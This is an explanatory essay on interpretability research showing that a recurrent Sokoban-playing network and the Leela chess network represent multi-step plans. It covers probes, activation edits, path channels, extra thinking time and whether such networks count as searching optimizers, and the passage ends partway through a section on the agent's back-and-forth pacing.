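# Neural networks that plan internally and still fail: evidence from Sokoban and chess

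## What planning inside a network means, and what robust success means

A neural network that plays a game takes in a position and puts out a move. It does this through layers of arithmetic, each of which computes a long list of numbers, called activations, from the list before it. A training procedure, not a programmer, determines how these numbers lead to a move, by adjusting the network over millions of positions until it produces good moves more often. The result is partly a large stock of rules of thumb, but researchers who looked inside two such networks, one for the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and one for chess, found that they also represent moves several turns ahead. Both networks still fail in positions where that much foresight seems enough to avoid the failure. Whether this is a contradiction depends on what we mean by planning and by reliably reaching an outcome.

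### Two games

Hiroyuki Imabayashi created Sokoban (Japanese for "warehouse keeper") in 1981. The player sees a grid of walls and floor from above. Some floor squares hold boxes, and an equal number are targets. The player moves up, down, left or right, and moving into a box pushes it one square in the same direction. If a wall or another box is in the way, nothing moves. The player cannot pull boxes. The player solves the level by getting every box onto a target.

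Because the player can't pull boxes, a single push can make a level unsolvable. A box in a corner can never move again, since the player would have to stand inside a wall to push it out. Unless that corner is a target, the level can't be solved, which players call a deadlock. A box against the outer wall can still slide along it but can never leave it. *PACE* (2026) contrasts Sokoban with the sliding-tile puzzle, where a player can undo every mistake.

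Order matters as well, because a box that sits correctly on its target may block the only corridor to the others. *Solvable Sokoban Without a Solver via Diffusion* (2026) concludes that step-by-step decisions fail and that the player must settle the whole sequence before starting. This is too strong as a general rule, since a player can solve plenty of easy levels by pushing the nearest box to a target, but it holds for the hard ones. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that the problem is PSPACE-complete for levels of any size. That puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, and nobody knows a method that is fast on every level.

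The levels in the experiments are small ten-by-ten grids with a solid outer wall, four boxes and four targets. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their agent with a reward of 1 for each box it put on a target, minus 1 for each box it took off again, 10 for finishing the level, and minus 0.1 for every step. Solving a level in 30 steps, the median solution length in the training set, earns 4 + 10 − 3 = 11 points if no box leaves its target. The agent gets no reward for planning itself, and every detour lowers its score.

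The chess experiments use puzzles from the website Lichess, each with one clearly best move. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, give an example in which White moves a knight to g6, where a pawn can take it. Black has no other reply. After the pawn takes the knight, White moves a rook to h4, which is checkmate. The knight move gives up a piece and is good only because of the rook move that follows. The principal variation is the best line of play for both sides from a given position. Jenner and colleagues count each side's turn as one move, so the rook move is the third move of the variation, although it is only White's second.

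### A network that moves at once, and an engine that searches

The chess network is one of the two parts of the engine Leela Chess Zero. It takes a position and produces a policy, which assigns a probability to every legal move, and a value, which predicts the result of the game. The network can play by itself by running once on each position and choosing the move with the highest probability.

The other part is a Monte Carlo tree search program, which calls the network many times before each move. It builds a tree of positions with the current one at the root. Each round starts at the root, follows moves down the tree to a position it has not yet examined, runs the network there, and credits the resulting value to the moves that led to it. Policy and value together steer later rounds toward promising moves. The engine then plays the move it has visited most often (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and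 Samek, 2025, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*). The engine thus works out real future positions by the rules of chess, while the network alone receives only the present position.

Training connects the two parts. Leela follows the design of AlphaZero, an earlier system that learned from games against itself. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) notes that the search makes those games slightly better than the ones in the existing training data. The policy learns to match the share of visits that each move received in the search, so it learns to produce in one pass what the search needed many rounds to find. (The version that Jenner and colleagues examined learned from search results that an earlier network had produced.) A network trained this way might well develop some calculation of its own, but it might also get by with patterns, such as the typical arrangement of pieces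 when a knight attacks two at once. To find out which, Jenner and colleagues switched off the tree search. Here, "the Leela network" means the network without that search.

The Sokoban agent is a Deep Repeating ConvLSTM (DRC), a network that carries a memory from one step to the next. It has no separate search program. Its designers also gave it no explicit model of how the game responds to a push, so reinforcement learning researchers call it model-free.

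### Plans, look-ahead and search

Taufeeque and colleagues define a plan simply as a sequence of future actions. Suppose three drivers have to get from a depot to a hospital across the river. Anna has memorized the turns: left, right, right, over the bridge. She has a plan, even though she hasn't worked out where the turns lead. Ben follows one route on a mental map until it reaches the hospital. He is using look-ahead, which means computing the consequences of future moves along at least one line. Carla traces two routes, estimates how long each will take, and picks the quicker one. She is the only one who searches, which Taufeeque and colleagues define as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. The candidates may be fragments, and a network may judge them by rough rules instead of exact predictions, but it must choose between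 competing candidates.

Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. If Ben notices on his mental map that the bridge is closed and changes his route to use the tunnel, he has evaluated a plan and repaired it. He therefore plans in this sense, even though he never compared two routes. A network could do the same, so evidence of planning is not yet evidence of search, which requires comparing alternatives. Jenner and colleagues state explicitly that their chess study tested for look-ahead along a single line and did not test whether the network compares lines.

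A network might also contain a plan that has no effect on what the network does. To exclude this case, Taufeeque and colleagues define a causally represented plan by two conditions. In these conditions, *z* stands for the network's present activations, *s* for a possible future state of the game, and *m* for a simple model such as logistic regression.

- Prediction: *m*(*z*, *s*) agrees, with sufficient accuracy on average, with the action that the agent later takes in *s*.
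- Causality: if researchers alter *z* so that *m* reads off a different action, the agent's behavior changes to match.

Suppose Carla has a passenger who knows her route. Someone could predict every turn by asking the passenger, but persuading the passenger that the route was different wouldn't change where the car went. The passenger's knowledge therefore meets the first condition but not the second. The definition sets no threshold for sufficient accuracy, so the strength of a claim that a network causally represents its plan depends on the figures reported with it.

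### Two definitions of an optimizer

Much of the interest in whether networks search goes back to Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Under this definition, a system's behavior doesn't determine whether it is an optimizer. A bottle cap dependably keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching and the cap does none.

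Hubinger and colleagues expect an optimizer to behave differently from a set of rules once circumstances change. An optimizer computes its actions to serve its objective, so they should keep serving that objective in situations that training never included. This expectation connects internal planning with robust success, but it rests on an uncertain assumption. In a footnote, they acknowledge assuming that search brings enough structure for a coherent objective, and say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one.

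In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint instead defines an optimizing system by its outcome. Such a system tends to move toward a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a much larger set, the basin of attraction, even if something disturbs it on the way. For example, if someone removes a wall overnight from a house under construction, the builders put it back and still finish the house. Flint's other example is a program that computes the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, it still arrives at 1.414. Flint does insist that every basin has a boundary, but this one is somewhat smaller than he makes it, because the same program settles on minus the square root of two when given a negative guess.

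A system can meet either of these definitions without meeting the other. A ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley from any point on the slope is an optimizing system for Flint, though it doesn't search. Carla, with her outdated map, compares routes carefully and still ends up in front of a demolished bridge. A fourth driver, David, doesn't plan but turns toward the hospital tower at every crossing, and in most towns he will arrive. Planning still has a role in Flint's framework. A fence across the valley would stop the ball, but a capable robot with the task of getting the ball down would lift it over. Planning would then be one of several ways to widen the basin, and experiments would have to determine how much it does so. Neither definition is generally accepted, and according to *Defining optimization*, a wiki page on the theory of agents, no formal definition of an optimizing system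 currently is.

### Three tests of robust outcome pursuit

Flint's idea applies to a game-playing network only when the network is considered together with the board and, in chess, the opponent. The network itself outputs one move and stops, so only this larger system can progress toward a solved level or a won game. A single bad move is therefore weaker evidence of failure than it looks. A chess network that overlooks a mate in two may still win twenty moves later, although in Sokoban a single bad push can make the level unsolvable.

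Flint measures robustness by how many ways, and how strongly, one can disturb a system before it stops moving toward its target. The most direct test is to interfere during play and see whether the network still reaches its goal. For example, one could force a Sokoban agent to make a push it would not have chosen, or a chess network to play a second-best move. The interference has to leave the goal within reach, since no Sokoban player can recover from a box in the wrong corner.

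A network's ability to recover in familiar situations shows little about whether it can recover in unfamiliar ones, so success there needs a separate test, such as Sokoban levels larger than any in training or rare types of chess positions. A network can fail this test by losing its competence or by competently pursuing a different goal. In an example of the second failure from Hubinger and colleagues, an agent trained in mazes where every door is red might learn to reach either doors or red things, and only a maze with blue doors would show which.

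In both of these tests, chance or the experimenter determines the difficulty, whereas an adversary picks the situations the network handles worst. Suppose that a network goes wrong in one position out of a million. A test on 10,000 random positions has about a one in a hundred chance of including such a position, so the network will usually look flawless. But an opponent who has found a way to steer the game there will win every time. Average performance and resistance to an adversary are therefore separate, and we can't infer one from a high score on the other. Robust outcome pursuit, in the full sense, means reaching the same outcome after disturbances, in unfamiliar situations, and against opponents who look for weaknesses.

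### Tools for looking inside

These tests measure only behavior. An agent that solves hard levels may be planning, or it may have learned a very good set of habits. Distinguishing the two requires tools that work on the network's activations.

A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that researchers train to predict a fact, such as the direction a box will move next, from a network's activations. If the probe succeeds on new data, the activations contain the fact in an easily extracted form. Because the probe might compute the fact itself, researchers compare it with a control. Bush and colleagues train the same kind of probe on the board instead of the activations, and Jenner and colleagues train one on a copy of the Leela network with random parameters.

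The logit lens feeds the activations after an intermediate layer directly into the network's output stage. This gives the move the network would rank highest if the remaining layers contributed nothing. The Leela network rescales its activations at every layer, so Sandmann and colleagues had to adapt the method by setting the later layers' contributions to zero while keeping the rescaling.

Both of these tools only read activations. Activations contain much information that later layers never use, and a successful reading can have an explanation other than planning. For example, a probe that predicts a push to the left may only be detecting an empty target just to the left of the box. Taufeeque and colleagues, following an argument by Kenneth Li and colleagues, stress that one has to change the activations and see whether the behavior changes accordingly.

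Activation patching uses two runs of the network, one on the original position and one on a slightly altered version. Researchers copy some activations from the second run, such as those for one square at one layer, into the first run and let it continue. If the correct move becomes much less likely, the activations they replaced carried information the network needed. Jenner and colleagues chose alterations that change the Leela network's preferred move but hardly affect a weaker network, so that the comparison would capture more than surface features. They measure the drop in log odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of the correct move. A drop of 1 lowers a move's probability from 50% to about 27%.

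Ablation means removing a component, typically by setting it to zero, and measuring what gets worse. The component can be as small as a single connection that carries information from one square to another. Removing a component may also damage the network in ways unrelated to the hypothesis, so Jenner and colleagues made comparable cuts elsewhere and checked that those did much less harm.

Steering pushes the activations in a chosen direction, often one that a probe has supplied. Bush and colleagues simply add the probe's direction *p* to the activations *h*. Taufeeque and colleagues look for the smallest change that raises the probe's score, *h* · *p*, to a chosen level α, which gives the new activations as

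*h*′ = *h* + (*p* / ‖*p*‖²) · max(0, α − *h* · *p*).

If the score is already at α or above, the edit changes nothing. If the score is lower, the edit adds just enough of *p* to raise it to α. Too low an α may have no effect, and too high an α can make the agent act at random, so a change in behavior proves little unless the box then goes in the direction that the edited activations indicate.

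## How the Sokoban agent stores and builds its plan

Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced the DRC in 2019. It solved Sokoban levels about as well as agents with a built-in planning program, and it solved more levels when it had extra time before its first move. They concluded from the network's behavior alone that it plans. Two groups have since looked for the plan in the network's activations, and one then traced how the network's weights build the plan. The groups share a member, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, but examined separately trained networks.

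### The network and its training

The network receives the board as a tiny image with one pixel per square, whose color shows whether the square holds a wall, a box, a target or the player. An encoder of two convolutional layers turns this image into 32 numbers per square. A convolution computes a square's new value from the values in a small patch around it, using the same set of weights, called a kernel, for every square. What the network learns about pushing a box to the right in one corner therefore applies everywhere else on the board.

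Three ConvLSTM layers come next, and these carry the network's memory. Each has 32 channels. A channel holds one number for every square, so we can picture it as a transparent sheet that lies on top of the board. Every layer keeps two stacks of such sheets, a cell state *c* and a hidden state *h*, and updates them as follows:

*c*(new) = *f* · *c*(old) + *i* · *j*

*h* = *o* · tanh(*c*(new))

Convolutions with 3×3 kernels compute *f*, *i*, *j* and *o* each time from the encoded board, the layer's own hidden state and the hidden state of the layer before it. *f*, which lies between 0 and 1, determines how much of the old cell state remains, and *i* · *j* is what the layer adds. *o* determines how much of the result passes on to other layers. In most networks of this type *o* lies between 0 and 1, but in the DRC it ranges from −1 to 1, so it can also turn a value negative, which matters at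 dead ends.

The hidden state is a more important memory than the cell state. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting learned search*, replaced the cell state with its average at the start of every move, and performance fell by about 21%. When they did the same to the hidden state, the network solved no levels.

In DRC(3,3), three layers run in sequence, and the network goes through all of them three times before each move. Researchers call each pass a tick. The third layer's output feeds into the first layer at the next tick, so nine layers of computation lie between a new board and the next move. A 3×3 kernel carries information only one square further each time it is applied. As a shortcut for longer distances, the network also feeds each channel's average and maximum over the whole board into the computation for the next move. An ordinary layer of 256 units takes the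 third layer's final hidden state and produces a probability for each of the four moves and an estimate of future reward.

Taufeeque and colleagues trained their network for about two billion moves on 900,000 levels, rewarding it only with points for boxes and finished levels, minus a small penalty per step. The training also discounts future reward by 3% per step, so the 10 points for finishing a level count as 10 × 0.97³⁰ ≈ 4 points when the finish is 30 steps away. Like the step penalty, this favors shorter solutions. After training, the network solved 99.3% of test levels of the kind it had trained on and 76.6% of a medium-difficulty set, which Guez and colleagues had assembled from levels that earlier DRC networks failed. The network has 1.29 million parameters, of which about 0.8 million belong to the final readout and fewer than half a million are left for building the plan.

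The agent that Bush and colleagues examined has the same three layers and three ticks. They trained it for 250 million moves and gave it the board as an eight-by-eight grid of symbols, without the outer wall.

### Reading the plan and editing it

Bush and colleagues guessed that a network with this structure would store its plan square by square. They trained linear probes to predict two facts about each square: the direction in which the agent will push the next box that leaves it, and the direction from which the agent will next step onto it. In either case, the correct answer is "never" if the event won't happen again. Each probe received only the 32 numbers of one layer's cell state at that square. With 160 parameters, it had little capacity to work out a plan by itself, yet it did far better than the same kind of probe trained on the board. Adding the eight neighboring squares barely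 helped, so the network seems to store the information about a square at that square.

If we draw the predicted pushes on the board as arrows, they mostly join up into routes from boxes to targets. Some plans have flaws, such as a missing arrow in the middle of a route. Bush and colleagues found fewer mistakes in the boxes' routes than in the agent's own path, where most mistakes occurred on stretches when the agent was walking without pushing a box.

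Taufeeque and colleagues measured the same kind of plan on much harder levels. Their box-direction probe reads all three layers at once, 192 numbers per square, and also predicts the direction of the next push from each square. It reached an F1 score of 86.4%. F1 is 2*pr* / (*p* + *r*), where *p* is the share of the probe's positive predictions that are right and *r* is the share of actual cases that it finds. Simple accuracy would overstate the probe's performance, because no box ever crosses most squares and "never" is usually the right answer. The probe correctly predicts at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happen.

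The 86.4% figure excludes the first five steps of each level, when the plan is still forming. It measures how well the plan matches the agent's own later moves, not whether the plan solves the level. If the network plans to push a box into a corner and the agent then does so, every arrow on the way to the corner counts as correct.

Taufeeque and colleagues edited the plan to test whether the network uses it. On the square under a box, they raised the score for one direction, set the scores for the other directions to zero, and checked whether the box moved in the new direction. They did the same for three other probes, which predict which direction the agent will move from a square, which box it will move next, and which target it will fill next.

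| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Edits that work, on average | Edits that work, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the next push from a square | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent's next step from a square | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box moves next | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target gets the next box | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that edits tended to fail when the new direction would have created an obvious deadlock, for example by putting a box against a wall that it would have to leave again. For the "best case" figure of 82.5%, they therefore tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if at least one worked without such a deadlock. This correction is sensible, but it also gives the edit three chances instead of one. If each attempt had an independent 49.3% chance of working, at least one of three would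 work 1 − 0.507³ ≈ 87% of the time, which is more than 82.5%. So I would put more weight on the average. An edit to one square turns the box about half the time, even though the neighboring squares still hold the old plan. This is about seven times the success rate for the agent-direction probe.

Bush and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They built some levels with a short and a long route for the agent to reach the boxes, and others with a short and a long route for a box to reach its target. They added the probe's "never" direction to squares on the short route and the appropriate arrow at the start of the long route. The agent took the long route in 90.1% to 98.8% of cases, depending on the layer they edited, but the box took it in only 56.2% to 80.6%. Edits with random directions of similar size worked in at most about a third of cases.

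The difference probably comes from the levels. In the levels that Bush and colleagues designed for the first of these tests, the agent has to walk a long way before any box is involved. In ordinary levels, its route often depends on the box it is about to push, so an edit to its own path conflicts with the plan for the box. The edits by Bush and colleagues also covered several squares and continued over many steps. Both studies support the view that the agent represents a plan that causally affects its actions, but on normal levels that plan is mainly about boxes.

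### Where the plan is

A probe adds up the values of many channels, so it can't show which of them hold the plan. For their 2025 paper on the mechanism, Taufeeque and colleagues examined all 96 channels of the hidden state by hand. They found 20 that each represent pushing a box in one direction, 10 that each represent the agent moving in one direction, and 29 that combine several directions. They call these 59 the path channels. In a box-right channel, a high value on a square means that if a box is there, the agent will push it right. Of the other channels, 8 mostly mark the targets, 8 hold the next move, and 21 have no clear meaning.

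Two boxes may have to cross the same square in different directions, so the network needs to store more than one direction per square. It has short-term channels for roughly the next 10 steps and long-term channels for pushes 10 to 50 steps away. Suppose the first box has to go right and the second, twenty steps later, has to go down. At first, "right" is active in the short-term channels and blocks "down" from entering them, so "down" is active only in the long-term channels. Once the first box has passed, "right" stops blocking "down", which then moves into the short-term channels.

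With these labels, the researchers could edit the plan directly instead of through a probe. Changing the box channels altered the agent's move in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for the probe. Changing the agent channels did so in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for the probe. The researchers again counted a success if any alternative move worked, so these figures should be compared with the best case in the table, not the average. They explain that the agent channels score lower because they only have an effect while the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included moments when it was.

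The network turns its plan into a move in a few steps. The agent channels copy the box's route, shifted by one square because the agent stands behind the box, and add a route from the agent to the box. Four more channels extract the direction at the agent's current square, and another four spread that direction across the whole board for the readout to use. Editing these last four channels changes the move in 99.7% of cases, which is expected because they contain only the next move.

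### How the network builds a path

A small example shows how the kernels produce a route. The grid below has an outer wall around it. The box (o) is on B2, a wall (#) is on C2, and the target (x) is on D4.

```
     A  B  C  D
 1   .  .  .  .
 2   .  o  #  .
 3   .  .  .  .
 4   .  .  .  x
```

The encoder starts the paths by activating squares that lie ahead of a box in a channel's direction and squares from which a push in that direction leads toward a target. Together with the first kernels behind it, it covers a nine-by-nine patch of squares, so it can detect a box or target up to four squares away. In our example, B2 gets some activation in both the box-down and box-right channels. C4 becomes active in the box-right channel because one push to the right moves a box from C4 to the target.

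Next, other kernels extend the route from both ends at the same time. One type copies a value to the next square in the channel's direction, and another copies it to the square before. "Down" spreads from B2 to B3, and "right" spreads backward from C4 to B4. The two pieces now connect, because a box that moves down from B2 and B3 arrives at B4, where the route to the target begins.

Other kernels handle turns by copying a value from one direction's channel into another's. Their weights are smaller than those for going straight, so a path tends to run straight until something stops it, and turns there. In our example, the box could also go along row 3 and then down to the target, but that route has two turns instead of one and starts out weaker. Channels that mark targets, together with the encoder, stop the extension by adding negative values at targets, next to boxes and at walls, which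 cancel values that spread too far.

In this example, with made-up numbers, box-right starts at 0.6 on B2 and box-down at 0.5. The wall on C2 puts −0.8 into the box-right channel. The kernels that extend paths also carry negative values along them, so if half of the −0.8 reaches B2, box-right falls to 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

Next, the directions compete in the short-term channels, where each direction lowers the values of the others on the same square. If each subtracts half its value from the other, box-right goes to 0.2 − 0.25 = −0.05 and box-down to 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, so only box-down remains active. Each direction also reinforces itself, which keeps the remaining one from fading. The agent can now stand on B1 and push the box down twice, then walk around to A4 and push it right twice. After every move, the new positions of the agent and boxes add values that erase the part of the plan the agent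 has just carried out.

The wall in this example is right next to the box, but Taufeeque and colleagues show the same process over a longer distance in a 20 by 20 level. The path growing backward from the target reaches a junction, continues straight up because straight extension is stronger, turns at a wall, and then runs into another wall. The negative value from this last wall travels back along the path and weakens the upward direction at the junction. The alternative direction then takes over and soon meets the path from the box. When the researchers forced the values at the wall to be positive, the network did not switch directions and drew its route straight through the wall.

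They repeated this intervention on 512 levels. They looked for moments when the value of a planned push fell by more than half in one step, just after a neighboring square had turned negative, and then made the negative value positive. This prevented the fall in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels but only 48.9% in the short-term ones. They suggest that negative values in the short-term channels also have other functions, such as competition between directions. That is plausible, but they haven't filtered out these cases to check.

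To test the competition between routes, researchers built a level with two equally good routes, down then right or right then down. Both routes were active at first, but the slightly stronger one displaced the other within two moves. When the researchers set the kernels connecting the two directions to zero, both routes stayed active.

The mechanism also explains several things Bush and colleagues had noticed with their probes. For example, plans grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, often several in a single tick. When they removed the agent from some levels, the network still connected boxes to targets, which makes sense if paths start at boxes and targets and the agent's own route comes later. In some of these levels the finished plan disappeared after many steps, and they have no explanation for this.

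### How much of the network this explains

If the path channels hold the plan, the network should depend on them for memory. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by limiting the memory of one group of channels at a time. At each move, they replaced the group's values with what the network computes from the previous board when it starts with an empty memory. The channels could still do short calculations, but they couldn't keep anything from earlier moves. Limiting the 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6% compared with the intact network, while limiting the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. To check whether group size alone explained the difference, they also limited a random 37 of the path channels, and the solve rate still fell by 41.3%.

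This is good evidence that the path channels hold most, but not all, of the useful memory. The 21 channels without a label seem to matter more on difficult levels. Taufeeque and colleagues also can't explain how the network decides when to leave one box and continue with another. Moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the network's plan for reasons unrelated to the best solution.

To check whether these findings were peculiar to one network, the researchers trained four more with different random starting weights and searched them automatically for path channels. The search accepted a channel if it almost perfectly distinguished squares with a particular future move from squares without it (an area under the curve above 0.95, where 0.5 is chance). It found 28 to 36 such channels in each new network and 38 in the original. All five networks had short-term and long-term channels and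 similar kernels for extending paths, and most showed clear competition between directions. The automatic labels agreed only moderately with the ones made by hand, with an F1 score of 73.7%. These results show that training tends to produce the same parts. The parts are probably equally important in every network, but the researchers didn't repeat the ablations on the new networks to confirm this.

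The competition between directions appears early in training. The researchers measured it as (*s* − *k*) / (|*s*| + |*k*|), where *s* is the average weight with which each direction affects itself and *k* is the average weight with which it affects the others. This is +1 if directions support themselves and inhibit each other. It was near −1 for the first 10 million moves and reached +1 at 19 million, less than 1% of the way through training. Afterward the weights grew, but the pattern stayed the same.

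### Whether this is search

The researchers agree that the DRC forms and uses plans, but have given different answers on whether it searches, that is, chooses between competing plans.

In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't choose between plans by comparing their values. They had seen it replace one plan with another, but they hadn't found two plans present at once or any comparison of their values. The network does estimate the future reward of the whole position, so they tested whether it also values individual plans. A probe on the entire board explained 97.7% to 99.7% of the variation in the network's estimate. Probes on single squares explained 41.0% to 79.2%, and their outputs showed no sign of separate values for separate plans. A probe given only the average of each channel over the board did nearly as well as the full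 one. The probes may therefore reflect little more than the number of squares the agent still has to cross, which almost determines the remaining reward.

They also compared the network with A*, a standard search algorithm. The network didn't reliably need more thinking steps on levels where A* has to examine more positions. This shows only that the network doesn't work like A*. They acknowledge that it might search by other rules. The network may also contain a value that a linear probe can't find.

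Bush and colleagues instead described what they saw as similar to "parallelized bidirectional search". In one of their examples, the network first plans to push a box through a short corridor, where the box would cut the agent off from another box and its target. A few ticks later, the plan shows a longer route around the corridor. In another, the network plans to send two boxes to the same target and then redirects one of them. These examples show that the network corrects bad plans, but they come from levels that the researchers designed by hand for clear pictures, and there is no count of how often such corrections fail to happen. The network may also be only repairing a single plan, as Ben does at the closed bridge.

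The study of the mechanism supplied part of what had been missing in 2024. Two routes for the same box can be active at once, and competition between directions selects one. In the June 2025 version of their paper, Taufeeque and colleagues therefore called this learned search. They described the values in the path channels as the analogue of a value function, which in reinforcement learning estimates future reward. The current version, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, more cautiously describes the algorithm as "planning-like". It still compares the activations to a Q function, which estimates the reward expected from taking a particular action in a particular state.

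One of their own experiments shows how loose this analogy is. They gave the network a level with two routes from a box to its target, one 13 squares long and the other 7, and set its memory so that both routes were already complete except for the last two squares. The network chose the longer route, because it arrived at the target with the higher activation. When they left three squares open on the longer route and two on the shorter, the network chose the shorter one. An estimate of future reward should have been higher for the shorter route both times, since six extra pushes reduce the reward by at least 0.6 points. The paper accepts that the values in the path channels don't reflect the length of a plan. Short routes normally win because activation moves one square at a time and completes them first. Carla would be planning this way if she didn't estimate driving times and took whichever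 route her finger finished tracing first, which would usually be the quicker one.

I think this counts as search in the broad sense, which allows for partial plans and rough rules of evaluation. The network generates alternative routes for a box, weakens those that run into obstacles and settles on one that connects the box to a target. There is little evidence that it compares whole solutions. The mechanism handles each box separately, but hard Sokoban levels are often hard because the boxes must be moved in the right order. A probe can read fairly well which box comes next, but editing this information changes the agent's behavior in only 5.5% of cases.

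For the same reason, one should be careful with another claim in the mechanism paper, that the DRC is the first clear example of an agent with a learned optimizer inside it. By Hubinger and colleagues' definition, a learned optimizer must have an explicitly represented objective. The DRC represents the targets and selects routes that lead to them, but it selects those routes by the strength of a connection, and nobody has yet shown that this strength amounts to an objective for the level as a whole.

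## Extra thinking time and pacing in Sokoban

The kernels that build a path extend it by only a few squares per tick, and the network runs for three ticks before each move. The agent may therefore start pushing before a long route is complete, or before the negative value from a wall at the far end of the route has traveled back to the box. If so, the agent should play better with more ticks before its first move.

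Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, tested this by making the agent do nothing for up to ten steps at the start of each level. The board stayed the same while the network kept updating its memory, so each of these thinking steps gave it three more ticks. Five DRC networks were tested on the same 5,000 medium-difficulty levels, and the share of levels solved rose by about 5 percentage points. An ordinary LSTM, which also has a memory but doesn't arrange it by squares, showed no such improvement. Extra time therefore helps only if the network has learned a computation that it can usefully continue.

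That computation might not be planning. The network could, for example, use the extra ticks to process the board more thoroughly. To rule this out, we need to know which levels the extra time helps with and what happens to the plan during that time.

### What six thinking steps change

Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave (2024), in *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, repeated the experiment on 50,000 medium-difficulty levels. This is the first version of the paper in which Taufeeque and colleagues later edited the network's plans, and it examines the same network. The network solved 76.6% of the levels without thinking steps and 81.3% with six, the highest rate for any number they tried up to 16. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Pacing Outside the Box*, describe the solve rate as flat or falling slightly after six steps.

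The literature gives two versions of this result. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) attributes the 4.7-point gain to showing the network the first board ten times, not six. The following breakdown compares each level with and without six thinking steps and settles which version is correct.

| Result with six thinking steps | Share of all levels |
|---|---|
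| Solved, but unsolved without thinking | 6.87% |
| Unsolved, but solved without thinking | 2.23% |
| Solved both times, with a higher return | 18.98% |
| Solved both times, with the same return | 50.16% |
| Solved both times, with a lower return | 5.26% |
| Unsolved both times, with the same or a higher return | 15.14% |
| Unsolved both times, with a lower return | 1.36% |

The four groups of levels that the network solves after thinking add up to 81.27%, and the four that it solves without thinking add up to 76.63%. The 4.7-point gain therefore comes from six thinking steps. The original experiment by Guez and colleagues used at most ten steps, which may be where the other number comes from.

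The net gain combines new successes with new failures. Without extra thinking time, the network fails 23.37% of levels. Six thinking steps let it solve about 29% of these, or 6.87% of all levels, but also make it fail about 3% of the levels it would otherwise solve. More computation can thus replace a working plan with a broken one, and on a few levels very long thinking does so reliably.

The choice of levels probably makes thinking time look more useful than it is in general. Guez and colleagues built the medium-difficulty set by erasing a small DRC network's memory after every step and keeping the levels it failed ten times in a row. The set therefore favors networks that can carry a computation from one step to the next. The network already solves 99.3% of ordinary test levels, so thinking time could add at most 0.7 percentage points there.

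Garriga-Alonso and colleagues used A* to find the shortest solution to each level in the medium set, then grouped the levels by the number of thinking steps at which the network first solved them. The groups that needed more steps had longer solutions on average. This is expected if the network uses the time to extend paths, since longer routes need more ticks. Path extension may also explain why the benefit of extra thinking ends so early. Six thinking steps are 18 ticks, which is probably enough for most routes on a board with eight by eight free squares.

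For comparison, the researchers trained a ResNet, which has no memory and computes its move from the current board alone, on the same levels. It has more than twice as many parameters as the DRC but solves only 59.4% of the medium levels. In the expanded version of the paper, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues could read future box moves from the ResNet's activations with an F1 score of 84.5%, almost as well as from the DRC's. The ResNet therefore seems to represent a plan too. But it computes this plan from scratch for every board, so showing it the same board again doesn't improve the plan.

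### Fewer premature pushes

Bush and colleagues forced their agent to wait for five steps at the start of 1,000 levels and applied their probes after each of the 15 additional ticks. The predictions of the agent's path and the boxes' routes became more accurate over those ticks. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues also measured the length of the plan by following the predicted pushes from each box and counting the squares with a predicted push. The plan became both longer and more accurate during thinking steps.

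These measurements are evidence against the idea that the network merely reads the board more thoroughly. Probe scores measure only how well the plan matches the agent's later moves, so they suggest that the plans get better only when combined with the higher solve rate.

In one level from the medium set, extra thinking time leads the agent to a better plan. The level has four boxes, A to D, and the agent has to push each onto the target with the same lower-case letter. Without thinking steps, the agent first pushes C one square to the right, then goes back to push A onto a, but by then B can no longer reach b. The agent still puts C and D on their targets, then mostly stays where it is, since the level has become unsolvable. After six thinking steps, it pushes A onto a before it touches C, and solves the level.

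The agent has to push C at some point, but it does so too early. A mechanism that draws a separate route for each box is prone to this mistake, because the agent can start on the first route that is ready while conflicting routes are still forming.

To see whether this happens often, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues recorded when each box reached a target, numbering the boxes by order of arrival. On levels that the network solves with six thinking steps but not with none, thinking delayed the first three boxes and made the fourth arrive sooner. The delay fits the idea that the network had been taking quick points from the first boxes in ways that kept it from placing the last one. The result for the fourth box is weaker evidence, because without thinking steps the agent by definition never finished these levels. Over all levels, thinking made every box arrive sooner, so it delays the early boxes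 only where a quick start would have been a mistake.

The researchers also show a level where thinking slightly hurts the agent's performance. Without it, the agent deals with A before B and finishes efficiently. After thinking, it starts with B and has to walk all the way back to A, so it still solves the level but with a lower return. They picked each of their examples from the first ten levels of its kind, so the examples show that these behaviors can occur but not how often.

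### Walking in circles

In another of the published levels, the agent walks back and forth between several squares before it touches any box, and then solves the level without a mistake. After six thinking steps, it walks straight to the first box and plays the same solution. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues call this back-and-forth walking "pacing" and suspected that it had given the network the time it needed.

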